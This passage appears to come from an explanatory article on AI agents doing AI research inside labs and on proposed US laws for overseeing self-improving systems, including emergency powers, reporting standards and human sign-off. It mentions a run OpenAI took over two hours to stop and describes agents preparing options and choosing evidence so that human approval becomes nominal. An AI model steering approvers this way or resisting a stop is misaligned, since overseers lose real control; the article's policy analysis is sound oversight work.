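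The 85 percent figure may exaggerate the substitution. Use of agents was growing quickly at OpenAI that summer, so other models would probably have gained some use anyway. If 20 of their 50 extra units came from ordinary growth, only the remaining 30 were substitution, which is about half of the decline. Computing power is also a poor measure of useful research, since a weaker model may need more of it to do the same task. A better comparison would show how many experiments researchers completed before and after, and how long each one took.

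The episode is also relevant to why labs value coding skill. If researchers switch to another coding agent as soon as they lose their first choice, agents have become part of how they work, whatever labs first built them for. Restricting a single model mostly moves the work to other models, so a lab that wanted to slow its research would need to limit the total computing power agents can use for experiments, or the decisions they can make without approval.

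### Proposed laws

Several bills in the US Congress would give the government a role in oversight, though none had become law when Pistillo and colleagues surveyed them in November 2026. The bill aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement, a bipartisan one that Representative George Whitesides announced in August, would have the government monitor self-improving AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would require frontier companies to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A 2025 Senate bill would require the Department of Energy to develop plans for containing dangerous systems.

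Emergency powers are useful only if officials find out about an emergency in time. OpenAI needed more than two hours to stop one run that its own staff were watching, and a government would presumably learn of such an event later than the company. California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, current rules largely don't require them to disclose how much research, review and decision-making they have handed to agents. In November, a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report how autonomously their agents do AI research, which would be a first step.

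Pistillo and colleagues want the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common reporting standard quickly, and they want independent assessors to check what companies report. They don't think voluntary arrangements will be enough for long. METR's assessment of Anthropic involved redactions, and a plan to verify how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through the project.

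Requiring human approval by law would be easier than making that approval effective. A lab could fully comply by having a person sign off on every large training run, while agents prepared the options, chose the evidence and recommended the answer. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this too, by giving approvers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. If they approved nine out of ten of the flawed proposals, the agents would in effect be making the decisions, even if the law required human signatures.
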